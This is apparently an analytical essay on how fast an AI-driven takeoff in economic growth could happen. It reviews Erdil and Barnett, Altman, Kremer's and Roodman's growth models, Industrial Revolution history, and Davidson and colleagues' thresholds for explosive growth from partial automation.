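In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett went further than Christiano, arguing in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that the closed AI research loop hardly matters. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Private research and development accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and private and public research together for about 0.4, or a fifth. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett infer that AI able to do any job would be worth much more outside research than in it.

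In Erdil and Barnett's account, growth accelerates mainly through the economic loop. Today, an economy that doubles its output can buy twice as many machines but cannot quickly raise twice as many workers. If AI can do the work, the extra output can also buy more workers, in the form of chips and robots. More production also brings more learning from experience. Erdil and Barnett think growth could become ten times faster than today, or more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a similar result from Epoch AI's growth models. In those models, if a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000, output grows by 30 per cent a year, which would double it in under three years.

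The one-fifth figure comes from decades in which the number of researchers grew slowly, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if that number suddenly rose a hundredfold. Even if most of the eventual income came from elsewhere, research could still start an acceleration.

Erdil and Barnett's claim about the order of automation matters more for the two accounts. Researchers do more than reason. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of the 14 tasks an occupational survey lists for medical scientists require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those six is among the five most important. The other eight involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will already be able to do most ordinary jobs. They therefore predict that AI will replace workers in several highly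 disruptive waves before it brings explosive growth, so nearly everyone will see the takeoff coming.

Medical science is a favourable example for Erdil and Barnett, though. AI research takes place largely on computers, and its failed experiments rarely hurt anyone. It is lightly regulated, its staff are very expensive, and the companies that would automate it know the work better than any other. 80,000 Hours adds that coding and AI research have relatively measurable results, which suits current models. The models of 2025 and 2026 fit this reply better than the order of automation Erdil and Barnett predict. They have advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, and have changed how AI companies work before replacing most shop assistants or estate agents. The prediction may still hold in laboratory science, where someone has to prepare the samples.

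In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu called an intelligence explosion implausible but expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. They thought the AI needed for this would not arrive before about 2045. Erdil and Barnett advise people to plan for AI to take over jobs over several years or even decades. 80,000 Hours estimates that a takeoff that depends mainly on chips and robots would take 5 to 20 years, compared with 3 to 12 months for an intelligence explosion that depends on algorithms. The argument from broad automation is the only one for a distributed takeoff in which growth becomes very rapid without a closed AI research loop, but getting there could take too long for the takeoff to count as fast.

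### Altman's several loops

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, included both accounts in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that scientists were already using AI to help build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described other feedback loops, in which the money that AI earns was paying for more data centres to run it, and robots might go on to build more robots. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the old way, those robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which could then build chip plants and data centres.

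Altman's essay does not clearly predict a slow takeoff, although Fortune (2025) took its title as a sign that he was in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that people soon treat each wonder as routine, but he also imagined AI doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. He did not estimate how strong any of the loops was or how long one cycle would take, and he did not argue that the loops would speed one another up. He also has a commercial interest in the prospect of rapid AI progress. The essay is evidence that the head of a leading AI company thinks in terms of several loops at once, but it does not show that a takeoff could happen without the loop inside AI research.

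Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and AI has since done so, most clearly in mathematics. It is too early to judge his prediction that robots would do tasks in the real world in 2027. The evidence is therefore stronger for the parts of his account that involve research and data centres than for the part about robots.

In July 2026 Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that even the models in the Hugging Face attack had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves. People had given them their task, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes a problem with Altman's gradual picture, since people could treat every new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. The claim about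 robots is easier to check, but Altman suggested only that robots might do useful work in 2027, not that they would build one another.

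## Did earlier accelerations in growth need a single breakthrough?

World population grew by less than a hundredth of one per cent a year around 10,000 BC and by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Kremer (1993) offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that does not depend on any decisive invention. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. One farmer's use of an idea doesn't stop another from using it, so a better plough can eventually raise harvests everywhere. The extra food supports more people, who produce more ideas.

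Two equations express this loop:

(dA/dt)/A = g × p

p = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

Here A is the level of technology, p is population and g is the inventiveness of each person. In the second equation, y is the income per person at which births and deaths balance. The number α is below 1 because each extra worker on a fixed amount of land adds less output than the last. Better technology lets more people live at income y, so the growth rate of population is proportional to that of technology, which depends on population. When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, which is explosive growth with a β of −1.

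Kremer compared the prediction with estimates covering a million years, some of which the table shows.

| Year | Population (millions) | Average yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across the full data, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War interrupted the trend, but growth later resumed at a higher rate.

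Kremer also compared regions where the loop had run separately. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Larger regions presumably started with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania, whose people had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last, since its inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. If size made no difference, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model also predicts their order better than it predicts their population densities. For the Americas in 1500 it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre, while the estimate in Kremer's source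 is 0.36.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Population growth peaked in 1968 and then slowed, because births fell as people grew richer. Kremer's fuller model includes this effect. In the model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so when technology improves quickly, income per person gradually rises, and beyond a certain income people have fewer children. New ideas then make people richer without adding many inventors.

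*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the steady exponential growth of the industrial era as a recent anomaly. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarizes Davidson's argument that AI that can replace workers could restore the feedback that ended around 1900.

### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Kremer's account has no turning points, but *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the history of world output into three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and about every 909 years after farming took over. The industrial period was heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth in each period was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before.

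The change from hunting to farming was sharp in Hanson's model, probably because the two competed for the same land and labour. The change to industry was much more gradual. Hanson attributes this to a simple cross-field loop, in which better farming freed workers for factories and industrial techniques improved farming.

Hanson's growth modes are more compatible with decisive events than Kremer's model is, because only a few of the thousands of large changes in history altered the growth rate of the whole economy. But neither farming nor industry was a single invention. Hanson tentatively suggested that the industrial mode depended on networks of specialists who exchanged knowledge. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years starting in 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

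If the next mode speeds up growth as much as the earlier ones did, output might double about every two weeks, and Hanson thought the change could come within a century. Two transitions are very little evidence for this forecast. The model also implied that growth was still speeding up towards the 6.3-year doubling time, which has not happened. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020).

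Roodman went back to a single accelerating process but added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change the path of output for centuries. The growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is world output, and any B above zero makes growth explosive. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling tends to take about two-thirds as long as the last. Fitted to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable.

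A toy example shows how several inputs can produce this acceleration together. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation it adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have grown in proportion to the other inputs. The example also needs labour to keep growing with output, which stopped happening when births fell.

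Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Compared with the simulations, output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and has been unusually low since 1990. A smooth curve therefore misses both the burst of growth in the nineteenth century and the slower, steadier growth of recent decades.

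### How much the ancient figures can show

Most of this work relies on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) calls the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted that almost no data existed for Germany until the late Middle Ages, but they still gave it a population for earlier centuries. They assigned 35 per cent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the exponential curve they expected to see. The economist Angus Maddison reused many of their numbers in his famous database.

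Scholars estimate early world output mainly from population, so long records of output are not independent evidence. Kremer pointed out that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps in their population data with exponential curves, this would hide faster-than-exponential growth instead of creating it. That is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but the filled-in figures would still be guesses, even if they understated the acceleration.

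Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little evidence that growth accelerated over a long period before industry, and thought that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. Christiano replied that the poor data remove one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500 and three steady exponentials fit that acceleration badly. Roodman also replied, objecting that growth can be explosive without being exactly proportional to size, but he conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that the data are bad.

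This disagreement matters most for forecasts. If growth has been accelerating for ten thousand years, the last century looks like a pause in that trend, whereas a one-off change gives little reason to expect another. The disagreement matters less for whether an acceleration needs a single breakthrough, since neither side attributes the change to one invention. The Industrial Revolution is a better test of that question because it is much better documented.

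### Coal, steam, iron and railways

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Engines of this kind burned so much coal that they made sense mainly at coal mines, where they let miners dig deeper and bring up more coal. Abraham Darby had started smelting iron with coke, which is made from coal, at Coalbrookdale in 1709. In the 1720s the Coalbrookdale works began casting iron engine cylinders, which cost less than brass ones.

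James Watt thought of a far more efficient engine in 1765 and patented it in 1769, but nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough for its piston to fit tightly. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem with a machine for boring cannon, patented in 1774. The engine then helped to make iron. In 1776, one of the first commercial Watt engines went to Wilkinson's ironworks, where it blew air into a furnace.

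Transport became part of the loop later. In 1804 Richard Trevithick's locomotive hauled iron from a Welsh ironworks, but it was too heavy for the brittle cast-iron rails. John Birkinshaw patented stronger rails of rolled wrought iron in 1820, and five years later the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened, mainly to carry coal. Railways made coal cheaper for engines and furnaces far from the mines, and they used a lot of iron.

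None of these inventions could have done all this alone. Watt's idea was of little use without Wilkinson's tool, and Trevithick's locomotive needed better rails. These dependencies also made the loop slow. Watt waited 11 years for someone in another trade to solve a problem, and more than a century passed between Newcomen's engine and the first public railway to use steam locomotives.

Such stories can make any set of inventions look connected. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, measured the connections using British patents from 1700 to 1849 and French patents from 1791 to 1844. They inferred that knowledge was passing between two fields if inventors who patented in one had often patented earlier in the other. They then fitted a growth model and estimated that British inventors' easier access to useful knowledge added about half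 a percentage point a year to Britain's growth, relative to France's, in the first few decades.

Part of this advantage came from British inventors having the best access to knowledge in certain kinds of technology. Those technologies helped Britain mainly because many industries, or large ones, used them, and less because they led to inventions in other fields. This is stronger evidence for gains spreading across the economy than for a feedback loop between fields. But the study explains a difference between two countries, so a loop that worked equally well in both would not show up.

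### Why the gains took decades

Economists now think growth during the Industrial Revolution was much slower than they once believed. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put growth in British output per worker at 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than the accepted figures implied. In 1992 Nicholas Crafts and Harley estimated that output per worker grew by only about 0.38 per cent a year between 1780 and 1830. They also found that efficiency gains were concentrated in a few industries, such as cotton and iron.

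Newer data haven't changed this picture much. Crafts (2020) calculates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that British output per worker rose by only 16 per cent in the fifty years after 1770. Growth in total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from given amounts of labour, capital and land, reached only 0.6 to 0.8 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860. Steam made a large difference only after 1830, more than sixty years after Watt's patent.

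But output per worker understates the change, because Britain's population was also growing about three times as fast as before. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries this would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but between 1770 and 1820 they rose by about 12 per cent. The economy's ability to support so many more people without becoming poorer was a large change, but it did not happen within a few years.

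Electricity was similarly slow to raise productivity, and in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) the economic historian Paul David asked why. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half, and the large rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

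Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-story buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Making these changes often meant building a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still made money.

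The dynamo was closer to a single breakthrough than anything in the history of coal and steam, but its effect on the economy still depended on new buildings, machines and ways of managing work. AI has reached users much faster than electric motors reached factories, because people can use it on computers they already own. The dynamo is a better comparison for work that a company must reorganise before AI can do much of it.

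### Computers that design computers

The history of computing is hard for both accounts of a fast takeoff to explain. Engineers laid out Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, largely by hand. Later in the decade they relied increasingly on computers to simulate circuits, and software eventually took over much of the layout and checking. Nobody could design a modern chip with tens of billions of transistors by hand. Computers have therefore helped to improve computers for about half a century, yet chip progress stayed close to exponential. Computers also spread to almost every other industry, including those that supply chip factories, but world economic growth did not take off.

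Chip research became much more expensive over time. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors every two years took over 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is the source of the eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites, and AI growth models often borrow such estimates. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their estimate includes spending on equipment. Research productivity fell even though the researchers had far better computers.

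The research equation shows how much the extra researchers mattered. Suppose β is 0.2, which corresponds to an r of 5, and density was doubling every two years in 1971. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, and each doubling would by then have taken about eight years. Doubling every two years throughout gives about a three-millionfold rise.

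As Ord recounts, Jones had already explained this pattern by suggesting that new technology directly brings diminishing returns but also supports a larger population, whose extra researchers keep progress exponential. In the chip industry, software took over only part of the design work, so companies still had to hire more engineers. The supply of suitable people grew at a fairly steady rate however fast chips improved, so progress stayed steadily exponential even though engineers had better tools every year.

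If this explanation is right, the history of chips is weak evidence against a software loop in which AI does all the research, because better software would then add researchers directly. It is stronger evidence against expecting an explosion from AI that only helps people with parts of their work, whether in one field or in many. But chip progress was also slowed by the need to build factories, develop new machines and run physical experiments. We can't tell from the record how much faster it would have been with an unlimited supply of engineers. If factories and experiments were the main limits, AI researchers would speed up chips much less than the explanation suggests.

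Growth has therefore accelerated without one decisive invention, most clearly during the Industrial Revolution, but the acceleration took decades. It took that long partly because, in Kremer's loop, extra food led to more inventors only after children had been born and grown up. A company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has a chip to run the copy on. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano described how this could make a gradual change look sudden. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it has little effect on total growth while it is small. Once it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. Nothing in the past grew that fast on such a scale, but Christiano still thought this growth was unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his own test.

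## How can gains that fade out alone accelerate together?

With β above zero and a fixed number of researchers, progress in a single technology slows as it advances. Adding a second technology can reverse this, even if that one would also have slowed on its own. Neither Drexler nor Altman calculated how much advances in each field would have to speed up the others for overall progress to accelerate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues derive the condition and plug in numbers.

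### Two fields that help each other

Take two technologies with levels A and B, each with a fixed number of researchers:

dA/dt = A^(1−β_A) × B^(s_A)

dB/dt = B^(1−β_B) × A^(s_B)

The new exponents, s_A and s_B, are spillovers. An s_A of 0.4 means that when technology B improves by 1 per cent, research in field A goes 0.4 per cent faster. If both spillovers are zero, each equation is the familiar one for a single technology. Otherwise growth is explosive if the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the diminishing returns:

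s_A × s_B > β_A × β_B

Suppose that β is 0.5 in both fields and both spillovers are 0.4. A 1 per cent advance in A speeds up research in B by 0.4 per cent. B then rises above its old path until new ideas are so much harder to find that the extra speed is gone, which happens when B is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 per cent higher. B helps A in the same way, so A's original 1 per cent gain brings it another 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per cent. Each later round returns less, and growth fades. With spillovers of 0.6, the first round returns 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 per cent, and each later round returns more. Comparing the product of the spillovers with the product of the βs gives the same result, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is below 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 is above it.

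The table shows the yearly growth rate of both technologies if they start at a level of 1 and grow by 10 per cent a year at first.

| Level of both technologies | No spillovers | Spillovers of 0.4 | Spillovers of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.3% | 15.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

Without spillovers, the two fields take about 600 years to improve a thousandfold. Spillovers of 0.4 cut this to about 100 years, but growth still slows throughout. Fields can therefore greatly speed up one another's progress without causing an explosion.

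With spillovers of 0.6, the thousandfold improvement takes about 50 years, and the equations reach infinity after 100. That growth is explosive, but too slow to count as a fast takeoff. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account for non-specialists by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also warns that if feedback across the whole economy is only just strong enough, output may take many decades to grow explosively.

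The two spillovers don't have to be equal. If A gets 0.9 from B and B gets only 0.3 from A, the product is 0.27, which is just enough. But help in only one direction is never enough, because one spillover is then zero and so is the product. Faster computers could transform drug research without adding to the feedback, unless better drugs somehow led to faster computers.

### Many weak links

With three or more fields, advances can also feed back through longer loops, from A to B to C and back to A, so comparing pairs is no longer enough. The general condition uses a square table of exponents, with a row and a column for every field. Each row lists how much the speed of research in one field responds to a 1 per cent advance in each field, including itself. Growth is explosive if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

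Suppose all the fields advance in fixed proportions, such as 2 per cent in chips for every 1 per cent in software. For one set of proportions, every field's speed rises by the same multiple of its own advance, and this multiple is the largest eigenvalue. In the two-field example, the proportions are equal. A 1 per cent advance in both fields raises the speed of each by 0.5 per cent through its own technology and by 0.4 or 0.6 per cent through the other, so the eigenvalue is 0.9 or 1.1. The percentage growth rate falls at 0.9, because speed rises by a smaller percentage than the technology does, and increases at 1.1, because speed rises by a larger percentage.

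Gains that would fade in any one field, or in any two, can accelerate in a large enough group. Suppose there are ten fields, each with a β of 0.5, and each gets a spillover of 0.06 from each of the other nine. No pair comes close to exploding on its own, because the product of its two spillovers is 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 and would have to exceed 0.25. But the other nine fields together give each field 0.54, and 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04, which is above 1, so the ten fields explode.

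The example shows only that gains can accelerate together. Nobody has measured spillovers such as those between logistics and materials engineering, and the ten fields would fall short of accelerating if each link were 0.05 instead of 0.06. Davidson and colleagues therefore base their estimates on a simpler model, in which four activities help one another through only two channels, AI and money.

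### An economy that can buy workers

The four activities are software research, chip research, general research and production. General research covers the technology of the rest of the economy, and production covers making goods and providing services. People used to do all the work, but AI now does a fraction f of the tasks in each activity.

The size of the AI workforce is the efficiency of AI software, times the number of chips, times the performance of each chip. Doubling any of the three doubles the workforce. People and AI combine as follows:

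effective labour = people^(1−f) × AI workforce^f

If f is 0.2, doubling the AI workforce raises effective labour by about 15 per cent, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. If f is 0.05, the same doubling adds only 3.5 per cent.

Software research and chip research enlarge the AI workforce directly. The other two activities do it through the economic loop, by raising output, a fixed share of which goes on more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, an early slide presentation of the model, set out the estimates behind each link. We can find the condition for explosive growth by following a 1 per cent increase in the AI workforce through all four activities:

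- **Software research:** effort rises by f per cent. With a return to research of about 1, software improves by about f per cent, and the AI workforce grows by the same amount.
- **Chip research:** effort again rises by f per cent, but the return is 5, so chips improve by 5 × f per cent.
- **General research:** the return is only 0.32. Higher productivity also pays for more ordinary machinery, which raises output again, and this turns 0.32 into 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. The 0.6 is labour's share of income. The economy can then buy 0.53 × f per cent more chips.
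- **Production:** output first rises by 0.6 × f per cent. Once the extra output has paid for more machinery, the gain is f per cent, and purchases of chips rise with it.

If these four gains add up to more than 1 per cent, the AI workforce gets back more than the original increase, and growth is explosive. The condition is therefore:

1 × f(software) + 5 × f(chip research) + 0.53 × f(general research) + 1 × f(production) > 1

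Without AI, the economic loop is too weak to make growth explosive, because more machines per worker bring smaller and smaller gains.

Automation can raise growth substantially before the sum reaches 1. If each round of gains is half the size of the one before, all the rounds together come to twice the first gain, and if each is nine-tenths the size, they come to ten times the first gain. So the same small increase in f has a much larger effect when the sum is close to 1. Davidson and colleagues calculate that having AI do 8 per cent of tasks would double the long-run growth rate of output.

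### Where automation counts most

If AI does the same fraction f of tasks in all four activities, the condition becomes 7.53 × f > 1, so the threshold is 1/7.53, or about 13 per cent. The same division gives the threshold for any combination of activities.

| Activities in which AI does part of the work | Sum of their coefficients | Automation share needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.53 | 13% |
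| Software research and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Everything except chip research | 2.53 | 40% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| Production only | 1 | about 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | out of reach |

The last two rows are consistent with an older conclusion by Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed many growth models. They found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any assumptions, while fully automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

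Chip research counts most because of its return of 5. A 1 per cent improvement in chips and a 1 per cent improvement in software enlarge the AI workforce equally, but chip researchers have historically got about five times as much improvement out of each 1 per cent of extra effort. An automated task in chip research therefore does five times as much for the sum as one in production, and more than nine times as much as one in general research. (The shorter account gives the ratio to production as about ten, which does not fit the published condition.)

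The slides raise an objection to this. Tractors produced more food, which supported more people, who designed better tractors, yet growth did not explode. One answer in the slides is that diminishing returns are weaker in software and chips than in the rest of the economy. Another is that the model may leave out some limits.

The table partly supports the many-field account, because no activity has to become fully automatic. AI that does one task in seven everywhere would be enough. But the result depends heavily on one field, chip research, which supplies 5 of the 7.53 points. Without it, the threshold triples to 40 per cent. The model also has no direct links between fields like the one between Watt's engine and Wilkinson's boring machine. It includes engineering, logistics and non-AI programming in general research and production, where they matter only because they raise output. If direct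 links between those fields are strong, the true thresholds are lower.

The condition also doesn't determine when growth would accelerate. It gives the most weight to chips, but each round of the chip feedback loop takes a long time. Automating twenty per cent of chip research could be enough to make growth explosive, but that growth could still be slow to start.

### How soon the explosion comes in the simulations

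Davidson and colleagues estimate dates by simulating the model from starting values based on recent trends. A simulation ends in a singularity, the date at which output in the equations becomes infinite. That date is only a rough guide to how soon growth would become extreme.

In the best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in the other three activities. The singularity comes after about six years. If AI instead does 15 per cent of tasks everywhere, it comes after about 16 years, and at 20 per cent after about nine. (The paper's running text swaps these last two dates, but the caption of its figure has them the right way round. More automation brings an earlier singularity.)

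The sum in the condition is 7.53 × 0.15 = 1.13 with 15 per cent automation everywhere, 1.51 with 20 per cent everywhere, and 1 + 0.05 × 6.53 = 1.33 with full software automation and 5 per cent elsewhere. The software path therefore has weaker feedback than the 20 per cent path, but it finishes in six years rather than nine. The sum determines whether growth accelerates, while the date also depends on how fast each technology is improving at the start. Software is improving much faster than chips or output, so a loop that runs mainly through software starts faster.

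The six-year simulation gives the many-field account mixed support. It shows that when software can only just reach the threshold by itself, a little automation in other fields can push it over. But it also assumes that AI does all software research, which is most of what the single-field account requires. The nine-year simulation is a better example of a distributed takeoff because people still do four-fifths of the tasks in every activity.

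Most of the acceleration in such paths comes late. In a model with one equation, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. On a 16-year path, growth would be twice its starting rate after eight years, four times after 12 and 16 times after 15. The four activities of the full model do not follow this rule exactly because they start at different speeds. Still, the most dramatic changes on a 16-year path could come in the last two or three years, and the early years might look like an ordinary boom.

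### The chip estimate

The return of 5 for chips comes from Bloom and colleagues' data, so it depends on how accurately they measured research effort. If effort on chips grew twice as fast as their data show, the return would be 2.5 and the uniform threshold would rise from 13 to 20 per cent. With a return of 1, the coefficients would add up to 3.53 and the threshold would be 28 per cent.

Such an error is possible. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) cite an earlier critique that found the results of Bloom and colleagues sensitive to the choice of research measure, especially for chips. When they tested Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy, they could not show that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all. The two had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data contained about as much independent information as three.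 Research may still be useful, but these figures can't be used to measure how useful it is.

The weak result for the whole economy barely affects the threshold. Even if general research contributed nothing, the other coefficients would add up to 7, and the uniform threshold would be 14 per cent. The estimate for chips matters far more, and it comes from the same kind of data.

The assumed speed of chip progress has better support than the assumed return. The simulation uses 37 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as companies moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The figure also doesn't measure how much research effort each gain required.

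### The chess engine behind the software estimate

The slides list two values for the return to software research, 0.825 from a chess program and about 1.3 from other software. The published coefficient of 1 lies between them. Software can produce explosive growth without help from other activities only if its return is above 1. At 1.3, AI would have to do about 77 per cent of software research for that to happen, while at 0.825 even complete automation would not be enough.

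The chess program is Stockfish, a free engine that its developers have updated frequently for years. Erdil and colleagues chose it because its records are unusually good. They measured progress between 2013 and 2024 by converting each gain in its Elo rating into how much less computing power the engine would need to play at the same strength. A gain of about 100 points equals a doubling in efficiency. They measured effort by counting the tests that contributors ran each day to check whether a proposed change made the engine stronger.

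They then fitted the research equation to 255 measurements, allowing for sudden jumps. One very large jump came in 2020, when the engine's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit was a β of 0.476 and a λ of 0.392, which give an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error higher, so the chess data don't rule it out.

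The answer also depends on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value, but this method is accurate only when both quantities have been growing steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues found reasonably good statistical evidence that more testing led to faster progress, but they could not rule out that promising ideas had instead led people to run more tests.

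More importantly, chess may be a poor guide to AI research. Stockfish's developers can test a change by having two versions play many quick games. Developers of language models often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The daily test count also measures computing work as much as human thought, while the growth model treats research effort as labour that AI workers can supply.

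The table shows how the two doubtful returns affect the three simulated cases. Each entry is the sum from the condition, so growth is explosive only where the entry is above 1.

| Case | Published returns | Chip return of 1 | Software return of 0.825 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 0.67 |
| All of software, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

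Changing the software estimate hardly affects the two cases with equal automation everywhere, but neither produces an explosion if chip research has a return of 1. The case with full software automation still produces one unless both returns are low. A distributed explosion at these levels of automation therefore depends on chips having been as responsive to research as Bloom and colleagues' data suggest. Otherwise AI would have to do far more of the work, 28 per cent of tasks rather than 13.

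All these returns also come from periods when research effort grew at an ordinary pace. Ho and Whitfill note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that economists wrote the research equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An AI workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years would be far outside that range. The return could be lower at such speeds because some discoveries have to come one after another.

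### The starting values

The simulations assume that the number of software researchers initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 110 per cent a year, which means it roughly triples every year. This matches the pace of software progress, since with a return of 1, tripling efficiency requires tripling effort.

The pace of progress itself is well supported. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites research showing that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that better algorithms bring a gain of roughly threefold a year. It starts from the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

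The growth in researchers is harder to believe. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of about 85 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, or 2.3-fold each year, and that was one company during an exceptional hiring boom. Its spending on computing power grew faster, at about 130 per cent. A rate of 110 per cent is therefore reasonable for people and computing power combined, but too high for people alone. It also could not continue for long, because a thousand researchers would become more than 700,000 in six years.

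The investment rates are even less plausible. In the simulation, a quarter of all output goes into computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts actual capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A quarter of world output would be more than $25 trillion a year. Households would have to consume much less, or governments and companies would have to give up most of their other investment.

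A lower investment rate would not change the 13 per cent threshold, because the threshold depends on how much chip spending rises when output rises, not on its initial share of output. But the same feedback would take longer to build up, because the economy would start with a smaller AI workforce. A simulation in the paper's Appendix C is also slower than the six-year one. The six-year result is best read as an illustration of what the equations allow, and the paper describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope.

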